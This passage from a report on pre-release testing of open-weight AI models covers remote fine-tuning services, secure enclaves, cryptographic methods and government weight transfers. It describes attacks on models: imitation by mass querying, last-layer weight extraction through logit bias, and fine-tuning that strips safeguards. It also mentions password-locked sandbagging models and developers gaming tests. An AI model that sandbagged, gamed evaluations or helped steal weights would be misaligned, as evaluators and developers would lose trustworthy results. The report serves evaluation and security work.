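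OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and remaining customers will not be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The newest models the service supports for supervised fine-tuning are the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. An evaluator who wanted to fine-tune a current OpenAI model would need a special arrangement.

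Even without the filters, evaluators still couldn't run some tests. A cap on the learning rate or number of examples would prevent them from reproducing the well-funded attack that Wallace and colleagues imagined. Evaluators may also want to edit weights directly, for example by removing parts of the network or averaging its weights with another model's. NDIF can simulate some of these edits, but Tinker can't.

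Many people who download a large model will run a compressed copy, because the original doesn't fit on their hardware. Compression changes nearly every weight slightly, which might weaken a safeguard or reduce a dangerous ability. Remote evaluators can test only the versions that the developer hosts. The developer could easily host a 4-bit version alongside the original, but would have to think of it.

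### What an evaluator-grade interface would add

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build "research APIs" for trusted outside researchers. The developer would tell researchers exactly which model they were using, how large it was and how it had been fine-tuned. Researchers would see the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, choose how it samples from them, and keep access to old versions to repeat experiments. They would be able to do at least supervised fine-tuning and would be given details of the algorithm. They could also compare related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of safety training.

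These proposals came from a study of research on many topics, so they don't cover everything needed to test an open-weight release. Unrestricted fine-tuning matters more for such testing than a family of models in different sizes. The table compares the two kinds of commercial service against an interface that would cover most of the tests.

| | OpenAI's customer service | Tinker | Interface for testing an open-weight release |
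|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1 family | Public open-weight models | The release candidate, a safeguards-removed version and compressed copies |
| Training data | OpenAI rejects files that break its policies | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the evaluator, with no content filter |
| Training method | Fixed list | User's own training loop and loss function, low-rank only | Evaluator's own training loop and loss function, with full fine-tuning available |
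| Access to the result | Blocked if it fails safety checks | User can query and download it | Evaluator can query it but not download it |
| Internals | No activations or gradients to inspect | Log-probabilities | Activations and gradients, analysed on the server |

No single service offers everything in the last column, but Tinker and NDIF together already provide most of it for public models. The remaining work is mostly security and adapting the software to a model that nobody outside the company has run. NNsight, for instance, needs a description of the model's architecture, but a developer about to publish the weights loses little by sharing this early.

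### Imitation by mass querying

Someone with any kind of remote access can try to imitate the model by training another model on its answers. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, calls this functional imitation and distinguishes it from exact extraction, which recovers the model's parameters. Researchers imitated commercial translation systems this way before large language models existed.

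Imitation is also a normal way to build models. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide explains how to train one of its small models on answers from a larger one. Thinking Machines used data from other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling.

An outbound data limit gives little protection here because the evaluator is supposed to receive the model's answers. Even the strict limit of 15 kilobits per second discussed earlier would let out about 1.2 billion tokens in 30 days. The developer has a better chance of noticing the queries, for example if a biosecurity evaluator suddenly sends a million general questions about law and cooking that are not part of the agreed test.

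Imitation produces a new model with different weights. The new model learns mostly what the collected answers cover, and its quality depends on the starting model. The answers one evaluator could collect can't turn a weak model into a frontier model. A more plausible danger is that someone queries a version without safeguards about one hazardous subject, then trains a reasonably capable public model on the answers.

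### Recovering one layer of a production model

Researchers have also extracted exact weights through an ordinary query interface. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 in queries and that of its babbage model for $12.

The final layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Although the vocabulary is much larger than *h*, the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. After collecting more than *h* of these lists, an attacker can use standard linear algebra to find *h* and then the layer's weights, though only in an unknown coordinate system.

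OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of different tokens in turn until they had worked out every token's score. They recovered *h* for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that both values of *h* were right. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but didn't extract it.

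Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too, and both companies changed their interfaces after the team warned them. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing logit bias, or stopping customers from combining it with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer offer the queries the attack relied on.

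The final layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because the calculations there aren't linear.

Later work partly explains why the attack has stopped there. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows that, in a toy network, many different sets of weights below the final layer produce identical outputs. In one matrix, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights could take other values without changing the outputs, so no number of queries could reveal the real ones. The network's range of inputs was deliberately narrow, and Khilar leaves open whether a similar limit holds for realistic networks. An attacker might also be satisfied with different weights that work equally well, but nobody has shown how to find them from a large language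 model's outputs.

This attack gives developers little reason to hide log-probabilities from evaluators before an open-weight release. The release would make the final layer public anyway, and if the developer decided against it, an attacker would have only a fraction of a percent of the model. Access to activations needs much more care, since the method described above could recover layers throughout the model.

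### What outside testers have received

The remote access that evaluators received in 2025 and 2026 was mostly better versions of the prompt interface. OpenAI invited researchers to test its next models early, in a programme that closed to applications in January 2025, and suggested that they build new evaluations or demonstrate dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* does not offer fine-tuning or access to internals.

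Government institutes received more access. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had given government testers versions of their systems with some or all safeguards switched off. This let Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test individual safeguards separately and see what the model did without them. The main purpose was to find weaknesses in the safeguards of hosted products. Private evaluators have since received similar versions, such as the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol that METR tested in June 2026.

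These arrangements show that developers are willing to let outsiders query a model without safeguards, and can do so without handing over weights. There seems to be no public case from these two years of an outside evaluator remotely fine-tuning an unreleased frontier model on unfiltered data. This is surprising given how routine the technology has become. Developers may worry about what evaluators would create, or may not want to support another system shortly before a launch.

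### Whether a negative result can clear a model

If a model gives expert help with a weapon after an evaluator fine-tunes it remotely, the danger is clear, because anyone with the weights could fine-tune it the same way. If the model still doesn't give that help, the evaluator has to consider whether it lacks the ability or the training didn't work.

Fine-tuning results depend partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined how much safety scores varied with details such as the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. Across 150 checkpoints from two base models and two datasets, fine-tuning made the scores less consistent. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that an attack would fail. Even if 30 runs with different seeds all fail, the success rate could be as high as about 10% per run, which would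 give an attacker who tried 50 times a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The 30 runs are also much weaker evidence about other training methods, which an attacker could try.

Evaluators can check that the interface works by using it to recover a known ability. For example, the developer could password-lock a copy's skill at chess problems, as the red team did with the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' contest. The evaluator could then try to restore the skill by fine-tuning. If the skill doesn't return, a negative result on biology means very little. Success is only a minimum requirement, because such locks may be unusually easy to break. Evaluators could also run the same training on a public model, once through the developer's interface and once on their own machines, and compare the results.

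Remote evaluators also can't hash files they never see. They have to trust the developer about which model they tested until they can compare its token probabilities with those of the published version.

An evaluator may have 20 days to test a model, but attackers will have years once its weights are published. In that time, training methods will improve and computing will probably become cheaper. The evaluator therefore needs a margin of safety. If a model remains far below the danger threshold after many unrestricted runs, and the checks on the interface succeed, a remote test is reasonable evidence in favour of release. It isn't enough to clear a model that ends up just below the threshold. In either case, a negative result from the service offered to ordinary customers, with its filters and blocked models, shouldn't count for much.

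## Secure enclaves and cryptographic methods

With remote access, the evaluator has to trust that nobody at the developer reads the test questions and that the servers run the tests on the right model. A secure enclave replaces much of this trust with hardware protections. The developer loads its weights and the evaluator loads its questions into the same encrypted environment, and neither can read the other's data. Several cryptographic methods provide some of the same protection without special hardware, but they take far more computing time.

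### Why both sides want secrecy

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The developer wants to hide the weights and often the model's architecture. The evaluator wants to hide the test questions, because a developer who sees them might train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. Questions about hacking or biology may also be dangerous in themselves.

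Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and that software would have been hard to write without knowing the test in detail. Evaluators who use an API today can rely only on the developer's promise not to keep or study their questions. But the developer wants to know that evaluators are staying within the agreed test, and the obvious way to check is to read what they send.

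Before an open-weight release, the weights and the evaluator's questions both need to stay secret for a short time. Once the weights are public, evaluators can download them and run their questions privately on their own machines. Until then, a developer that has seen the questions could train the model to do badly on them, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model was safe to publish.

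### An enclave evaluation step by step

An enclave depends on two kinds of key inside the processor. The processor creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. The processor also has a permanent signing key, derived from secrets the manufacturer put into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

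Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describe slightly different designs. (Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular.) Combined, they give roughly this procedure:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on the code that will load the model, ask the questions and produce the results. The developer can supply a mock model with the same inputs and outputs, so that the evaluator can write and debug the test without seeing the real one.
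2. One side starts an enclave. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the test program, the system computes its hash. This is called measurement.
3. The chip signs a statement containing these hashes and a public key that the enclave has just generated. This is the attestation. It also includes a random number chosen by whoever asked for it, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
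4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the agreed code. If they match, the developer's key server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can open it. The evaluator does the same with the key to the questions.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and questions inside its protected memory and runs the test.
6. The agreed outputs go to whichever side is entitled to them. The enclave then shuts down, and its memory key disappears.

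The evaluator never has a readable copy of the weights, and the developer never has a readable copy of the questions, even if one of them owns the machine. If someone secretly changed the program, its hash would also change, so neither side would release its key.

A hash is useful only if people know which program it belongs to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and so the same hash. Without reproducible builds, the side that compiles the program could add code that copies out the other side's secrets.

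The attestation also covers only what the system measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an enclave system that Meta built to keep users' messages private from the company. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one case, the system read configuration files after taking its measurements, so an insider at Meta could have made it load malicious code without changing the hash. An enclave for testing unreleased models would need a similar audit.

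Enclaves also solve a problem with ordinary remote testing, which is that evaluators can't hash the weight files. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the enclave hashes the weights and signs a statement linking that hash to the test and its result. If the developer later publishes the same files, anyone can check that they contain the weights the evaluator tested.

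### Graphics processors and very large models

The first enclaves protected only a computer's central processor, but large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with built-in support for confidential computing, which means running computations inside enclaves.

A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two ways to bring a GPU into the protected area. The first uses a chip like the H100, which can receive encrypted data, decrypt it in its own memory and produce its own attestation. In the second, an operator attaches an ordinary GPU to an enclave on the CPU and blocks everything else from using that GPU. Data then travels between the two chips unencrypted, and the paper warns that this approach "is not airtight".

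The connection to the chips needs protection as well as the chips themselves. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that sent encrypted messages from a laptop to an H100 GPU in confidential-computing mode. The team wrote its own software because no published code secured the whole path.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and someone who could read this traffic might learn a lot about the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between chips out of their paper. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential GPUs could not yet be combined.

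Secure enclaves can now run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters within one server. In 2026, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a public model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight confidential H200 chips hosted by Tinfoil, a company that sells this kind of hosting. A year earlier, Tlaie and Farrell had considered enclaves the most promising way to protect inputs but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters.

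A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, so a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter leaves little working space. Larger models need several servers, and Trask and colleagues list encrypted clusters as future work. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between GPUs, which should help, but encryption doesn't hide when chips communicate. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has warned that this timing could reveal how a company runs its model.

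### How much enclaves slow a model down

In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, a confidential computing company, measured how much the technology slows an H100 GPU. Across three models with up to 70 billion parameters, most ordinary requests ran less than 7% slower, and the largest model hardly slowed at all. Calculations inside the GPU ran at nearly full speed. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data moving between the GPU and the central processor.

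The 2026 results are similar for ordinary use but much worse for white-box tests. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use on the eight H200s. The slowdown was 33.4% when Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AISI that copies out activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, traced the larger slowdown to how the tool works. Normally, the CPU records the hundreds of instructions needed for each token and has the GPU replay them with a single command. The tool turns this shortcut off because it needs to run its own code at each layer. The CPU and GPU then have to communicate far more often, and encrypting each message takes time.

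The tool itself costs more time than the enclave does. These are Tinfoil's timings for the same workload on an unnamed model:

| Setup | Without confidential computing | With confidential computing | Slowdown from confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% |
| Shortcut off, no tool | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% |
| Shortcut off, reading activations | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% |

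Reading activations makes the workload take 3.5 times as long without confidential computing and 4.4 times as long with it. An evaluator would have to schedule extra time, but the slowdown wouldn't make the test impractical. Tinfoil thinks a better tool could keep the shortcut for every layer it isn't reading.

The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so these figures are weak evidence about newer designs. Nvidia says Blackwell chips run at nearly the same speed with protection on, but none of the evaluation trials described here used them.

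Enclaves without GPUs are far slower. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits, in an Amazon enclave that supported only CPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of CPU cores without an enclave and 202 on a GPU. Based on the paper's prices, each token cost 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on CPUs without one, and about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but that compares CPUs without an enclave to the GPU.

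### Trials with AI companies and government institutes

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al., 2024) reports the first trial of an enclave for AI evaluation between two organisations. OpenMined ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and AISI, using an H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five questions from a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret tests.

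The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the parties spent most of the rest agreeing on and approving the code. Charnock and colleagues list the need for all parties to be online at once among the burdens developers would have to reduce before using enclaves widely. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer might not accept for a secret model.

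OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this trial did not protect any real secrets. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced OpenMined's second trial, which did protect real secrets. Two outside bodies tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unreleased safety questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

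The Gemini trial shows that a large company's lawyers and security staff will accept an arrangement like this. It is weaker evidence that the secrecy would hold if a partner were dishonest. An enclave's user normally relies on the cloud provider and the chip maker not to conspire against them, but Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model, because some of it was too difficult to replace with open-source parts, and outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to compare hashes. Google told AVERI about the uninspected code, and AVERI accepted the setup.

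Trask and colleagues do not report the model's scores or how long the tests took. They cite a slowdown of under 5% from an Nvidia blog post but did not measure it in the trial. The model was small and had been on sale for about a year.

Schnabl and colleagues instead used an enclave to publish a signed test result that the public can check. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Compression lowered the model's score on one general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so evaluators should test the version that the developer will release.

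Pour Demain's experiment comes closest to the deeper tests that open-weight models need. Its design lets evaluators read activations, steer the model and compute gradients with respect to the input. But the model it used, GLM-5.1, was already public, and no published trial appears to have had an outside evaluator fine-tune a secret model inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly exclude fine-tuning and interpretability from their paper, although enclaves don't rule out either.

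### What the outputs can reveal

An enclave protects data while a program runs, but the program's output can still leak that data. A dishonest evaluator could write a test that hides parts of the weights in its results, and a dishonest developer could write software that hides the test questions in harmless-looking statistics.

Test questions are much easier to leak than model weights. If each of 500 questions takes up 200 bytes, the whole test is only 100 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model fill a terabyte. A limit on outbound data can therefore protect the weights but barely protects the questions. Releasing only an overall score is much safer for both sides, because a score between 0 and 500 can carry only about nine bits of information, roughly one letter of text. Schnabl and colleagues' design releases one such combined result, but an evaluator can't learn from a score alone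 why the model failed.

AVERI's arrangement avoided part of this problem by sending the encrypted answers back to AVERI, whose staff decrypted and graded them without showing them to Google. Trask and colleagues also propose a way to run code that one side wants to hide. The hidden sections may use only operations from an approved list, all of which are unable to send data out of the enclave, such as adding two arrays of numbers.

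Secrecy also makes monitoring harder. In an ordinary remote test, the developer might notice an evaluator collecting the model's answers to train a copy of it, or fine-tuning the model on something outside the agreement. If the developer can't see the questions or training data, it has to rely on the rules built into the program. For a version of the model without safeguards, those rules should at least limit the number of queries and block the export of fine-tuned weights.

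### The difficulty of exploratory testing

Agreeing on the code beforehand works well for a fixed list of questions. It is awkward when an evaluator wants to follow up on a strange result, because a different program has a different hash and needs new approval. If each approval took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, 40 variations would take about 19 hours of both sides' time. The real total could be much higher, since security staff would take longer to review code that handles a valuable model.

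The two sides could approve a general testing program once, and the evaluator could then run it with new prompts, layers or training data without another review. NDIF already works roughly this way for public models, letting users combine a restricted set of operations as they like.

This flexibility weakens the protection. As the previous section explained, someone who can set a layer's inputs and read its outputs can recover its weights. An enclave running an approved program would carry out those instructions like any others. The developer would still need to limit the export of activations, and would have to set those limits in advance because it couldn't watch the session.

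### Physical attacks published in 2025

Enclaves are supposed to keep data secret from whoever owns the machine. In 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could defeat the main enclave products from Intel and AMD.

| Attack | Products affected | Findings | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | The team read and changed protected data on Intel's product and defeated attestation on AMD's | About $50 |
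| WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | The team recovered a secret key used to sign attestations | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | The team recovered signing keys and used them to undermine attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs | Under $1,000 |

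Intel and AMD accepted the findings but said their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it did not plan a fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk to its GPUs.

The vendors' position is reasonable for most cloud customers, who mainly fear hackers and careless administrators, because none of the three attacks lets a stranger break in over the internet. But that position is a serious limitation for model testing, where the machine's owner may be the party the other side doesn't trust. The 2024 trial relied on AMD SEV-SNP and the Gemini trial on Intel TDX. TEE.fail defeated both technologies, although nothing suggests that anyone attacked either trial.

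A stolen signing key is especially dangerous because its holder can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. A developer that accepts any valid attestation might then send the decryption key for its weights to a thief, who would get the whole model at once. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing the decryption key only to specific chips it knows are in a guarded building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs it, and logging each use.

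Their paper notes that RAND's guidance on defending weights strongly recommends confidential computing at its two highest security levels and requires protection against physical attacks. The products in the table don't provide that protection by themselves. For a model that a state might try to steal, an enclave is therefore useful as an extra layer inside a secure building but can't replace the building.

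Schnabl and colleagues considered running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. This would make the results more trustworthy, because anyone trying to falsify them would have to defeat every enclave, but it would also put the model weights and test questions at greater risk, since a flaw in any one product could expose them.

### Who should house the machines

If the evaluator houses the enclave, the weights leave the developer's premises and a physical attack could expose them. If the developer houses it, the weights stay in a building where they already exist in readable form, but the developer could attack its own machine to read the evaluator's questions. A third-party cloud provider has less reason to help either side cheat, though many cloud providers sell AI models of their own. Using one also puts the weights in another building that thieves could target.

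Leaked weights are harder to recover from than leaked test questions, because the developer can't recall them. An evaluator can write new questions, though good ones are expensive and the current result would be unreliable. For a model with dangerous skills, it is probably best to keep the server at the developer's site and add measures to protect the questions. An independent inspector could install the server in a locked cabinet, put tamper-evident seals on it, and film it until the test ends. The developer might still cheat, but it would have to break into a sealed machine on camera, which is far riskier than reading a log file.

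A neutral site makes more sense for a less dangerous model, or for questions that a government has classified. The operator should be independent of both sides, have good physical security and let both sides inspect the hardware. At least one other body should also check the attestation, which Google alone did in the Gemini trial.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, in which a neutral intermediary sees both the model and the test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the intermediary would hold both sides' secrets, and developers would have to give up some control.

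### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The evaluator encrypts a question and sends it to the developer, whose servers run the model on it and return an encrypted answer that only the evaluator can read. The weights never leave the developer's machines and the developer never sees the question, so both stay secret without relying on a chip maker.

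Homomorphic encryption doesn't prove that the developer used the right model. It is also extremely slow, because each encrypted number is much larger than the original and the methods handle only additions and multiplications efficiently. Other steps in a language model need long approximations. THOR, a system published in 2024, took 10.4 minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, which has only 110 million parameters. Later systems have run models with seven or eight billion parameters, but they take tens of seconds or more per token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for AI models at the necessary scale and speed, and Tlaie and Farrell reached much the same view.

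### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the inputs. The owner of each secret number splits it into random-looking shares and gives one to each computer. For example, to hide 7, the owner could pick 52 at random, then give 52 to one computer and -45 to another. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so that a single share reveals nothing. Each computer can add its shares on its own, but the computers must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token.

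In an evaluation, the developer would split the weights, and the evaluator the questions, into shares held on computers run by different operators. The weights stay secret only if the operators don't combine their shares, so secrecy depends as much on the choice of operators as on the mathematics.

PUMA, published in 2023, used three computers to run the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and took about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. SIGMA, a later system that uses GPUs and a trusted helper to prepare random numbers in advance, ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 44 seconds. That speed is practical for a few multiple-choice questions that need one token each, but not for long answers or tests with tools. Both systems also assume that all participants follow the procedure, so they protect against a participant who inspects the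 data they receive but not against one who sends false data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. The developer then runs the model on a test question and produces a proof that those weights gave that answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly.

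Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent a developer from inventing test results or using a different model. They don't hide the test questions from the developer, because the developer has to run the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two 2024 proposals for audits using these proofs both let the developer see the whole test. A proof also can't show that the questions were any good, or that the model performed as well as it could.

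zkLLM, presented in 2024, produced a proof for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, and the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. One pass can cover a question and its answer together, so 500 answers would take about five days on one GPU. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each answer from a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. A developer could share the work among many GPUs, but the test would still cost far more than running it in an enclave.

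Proofs of training are even further from practical use. A 2024 system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The short fine-tuning attacks in Che and colleagues' experiment used up to 16 steps, and proving 16 steps would take about four hours even for a model that small.

The table compares the four techniques. The largest models are those in the results described above, not limits on what the techniques could handle.

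| Technique | Hides the weights from the evaluator | Hides the questions from the developer | Proves which model ran | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the hardware and code are secure | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the attestation includes a hash of the weights | 744 billion parameters |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | No | 7 to 8 billion |
| Multi-party computation | Yes, if the operators don't collude | Yes, on the same condition | Not by itself | 13 billion |
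| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Yes | 13 billion |

Zero-knowledge proofs would be most valuable for a model that stays private, since outsiders might never have another way to check the developer's results. For an open-weight model, a proof would help mainly in the weeks before publication, when evaluators could get much the same assurance from an enclave, which can also hide their questions.

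## Sending a copy to a government facility or private laboratory

A developer can also send the evaluator a copy of the weights. The evaluator then has the same access that someone downloading the model later would have, and can test it where the developer can't watch. But the developer can no longer stop a test, look for signs of theft or take the files back. Government facilities are the most likely recipients because they have guarded buildings, networks with no internet connection, and classified knowledge that some tests need.

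### How a transfer works

No developer or government seems to have published a procedure for sending an unreleased model to an evaluator. Based on how organisations usually move sensitive files onto isolated networks, the transfer would probably work as follows.

A few weeks before the weights arrive, the facility's staff install the testing software and try it on a public model of similar size. The developer computes a hash of each weight file, encrypts the files with a new key and copies them to numbered, sealed drives, which a courier delivers. Once the facility confirms that the seals are intact, the developer sends the key by a separate route, so anyone who stole the drives in transit could not read the files.

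Staff first scan the files on a separate machine. Some models come in the pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program opens the file, so the developer should use a format that can't, such as safetensors. Staff then move the files onto the isolated network, perhaps through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. They decrypt the files, check the hashes and load the model.

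After the tests, a security officer decides which results the developer may see. The staff delete the weights and every version of the model the evaluators trained. A drive that has been connected to a classified network usually can't leave it, so the facility would destroy the drives instead of returning them to the developer.

Isolation can make a model look weaker than it is. Wallace and colleagues attributed much of gpt-oss's gain in biology to a browsing tool, and a model on an isolated network can't browse the web. The facility would need an offline collection of the papers, manuals and software that an attacker's model could find online.

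### Supplying enough processors

A server with eight H200 chips has just enough memory to run a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight. A common method of full fine-tuning needs far more, about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 terabytes, or 114 H200s, not counting working space.

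Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this memory use because it stores gradients and averages only for the small adapter. A laboratory with one or two servers could therefore run many useful tests, but not the full retraining that a well-funded attacker could afford. It could rent more machines, but the weights would then be in another company's building as well.

### What a copy adds

With a copy, evaluators can use any training method, edit weights by hand, merge the model with another, and compress it in every popular format. They can also hash the files themselves. They don't need the developer's approval for each new program, as they would in an enclave, and the developer never sees their questions.

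A good remote interface could offer many of the same operations, but a setting where evaluators can use classified knowledge is harder to reproduce. Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out alone. An AI company therefore can't simply write an answer key for a test of weapons design, and a model's best answers might be classified too. A weapons designer with a security clearance can tell whether a plausible answer would work, or whether a harmless-looking one supplies a missing step. An intelligence agency could also test a model's hacking skills against copies of secret systems or undisclosed flaws.

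Evaluators should mostly use this knowledge to grade answers. Fine-tuning the model on secret weapons data would teach it things that most attackers couldn't, so the result would exaggerate the danger of publishing the weights.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The clearest known case of a developer placing a closed model inside a government facility is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) that it would deploy o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer there. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. OpenAI promised a selective review of how they used the model for nuclear security, with advice from its researchers who held security clearances.

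In its own announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory described installing the models on Venado, a computer that would move to a classified network. By 28 August, Venado had moved and was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). None of these announcements mentions weights, but a computer that can't reach OpenAI's servers has to hold the weights to run the model.

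Venado had enough processors. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and 16 of them could hold a one-terabyte model with room to spare, even if they are the smaller of Nvidia's two versions, with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each.

The arrangement shows that a leading developer will trust a government laboratory with a valuable model. But OpenAI had been selling o3 since April, and the laboratory wanted it for national security research, such as studying how plutonium ages, rather than for pre-release evaluation. OpenAI had earlier worked with Los Alamos on an evaluation of whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. It is unclear whether the laboratory held the weights for that work.

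### Nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

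This was an evaluation, but both models were already on sale. It is also unclear who held the weights. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through Amazon, which runs separate cloud services for classified work, so the testers may have had access to it without holding a copy.

Anthropic didn't publish the findings, but it later described how the two sides got a usable result from secret work. After a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon. The list's classification level was low enough for the NNSA to share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic reports that in a test on a few hundred invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of those about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations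 about events in the Middle East, but a second step corrected this by summarising several flagged conversations together.

The classifier wouldn't protect an open-weight model, but the list might help a developer find dangerous material in its training data before releasing the weights. If evaluators couldn't share even the list, the developer might learn only that the model had failed. The developer could then withhold the weights but wouldn't know what to fix.

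### What the American and British institutes have received

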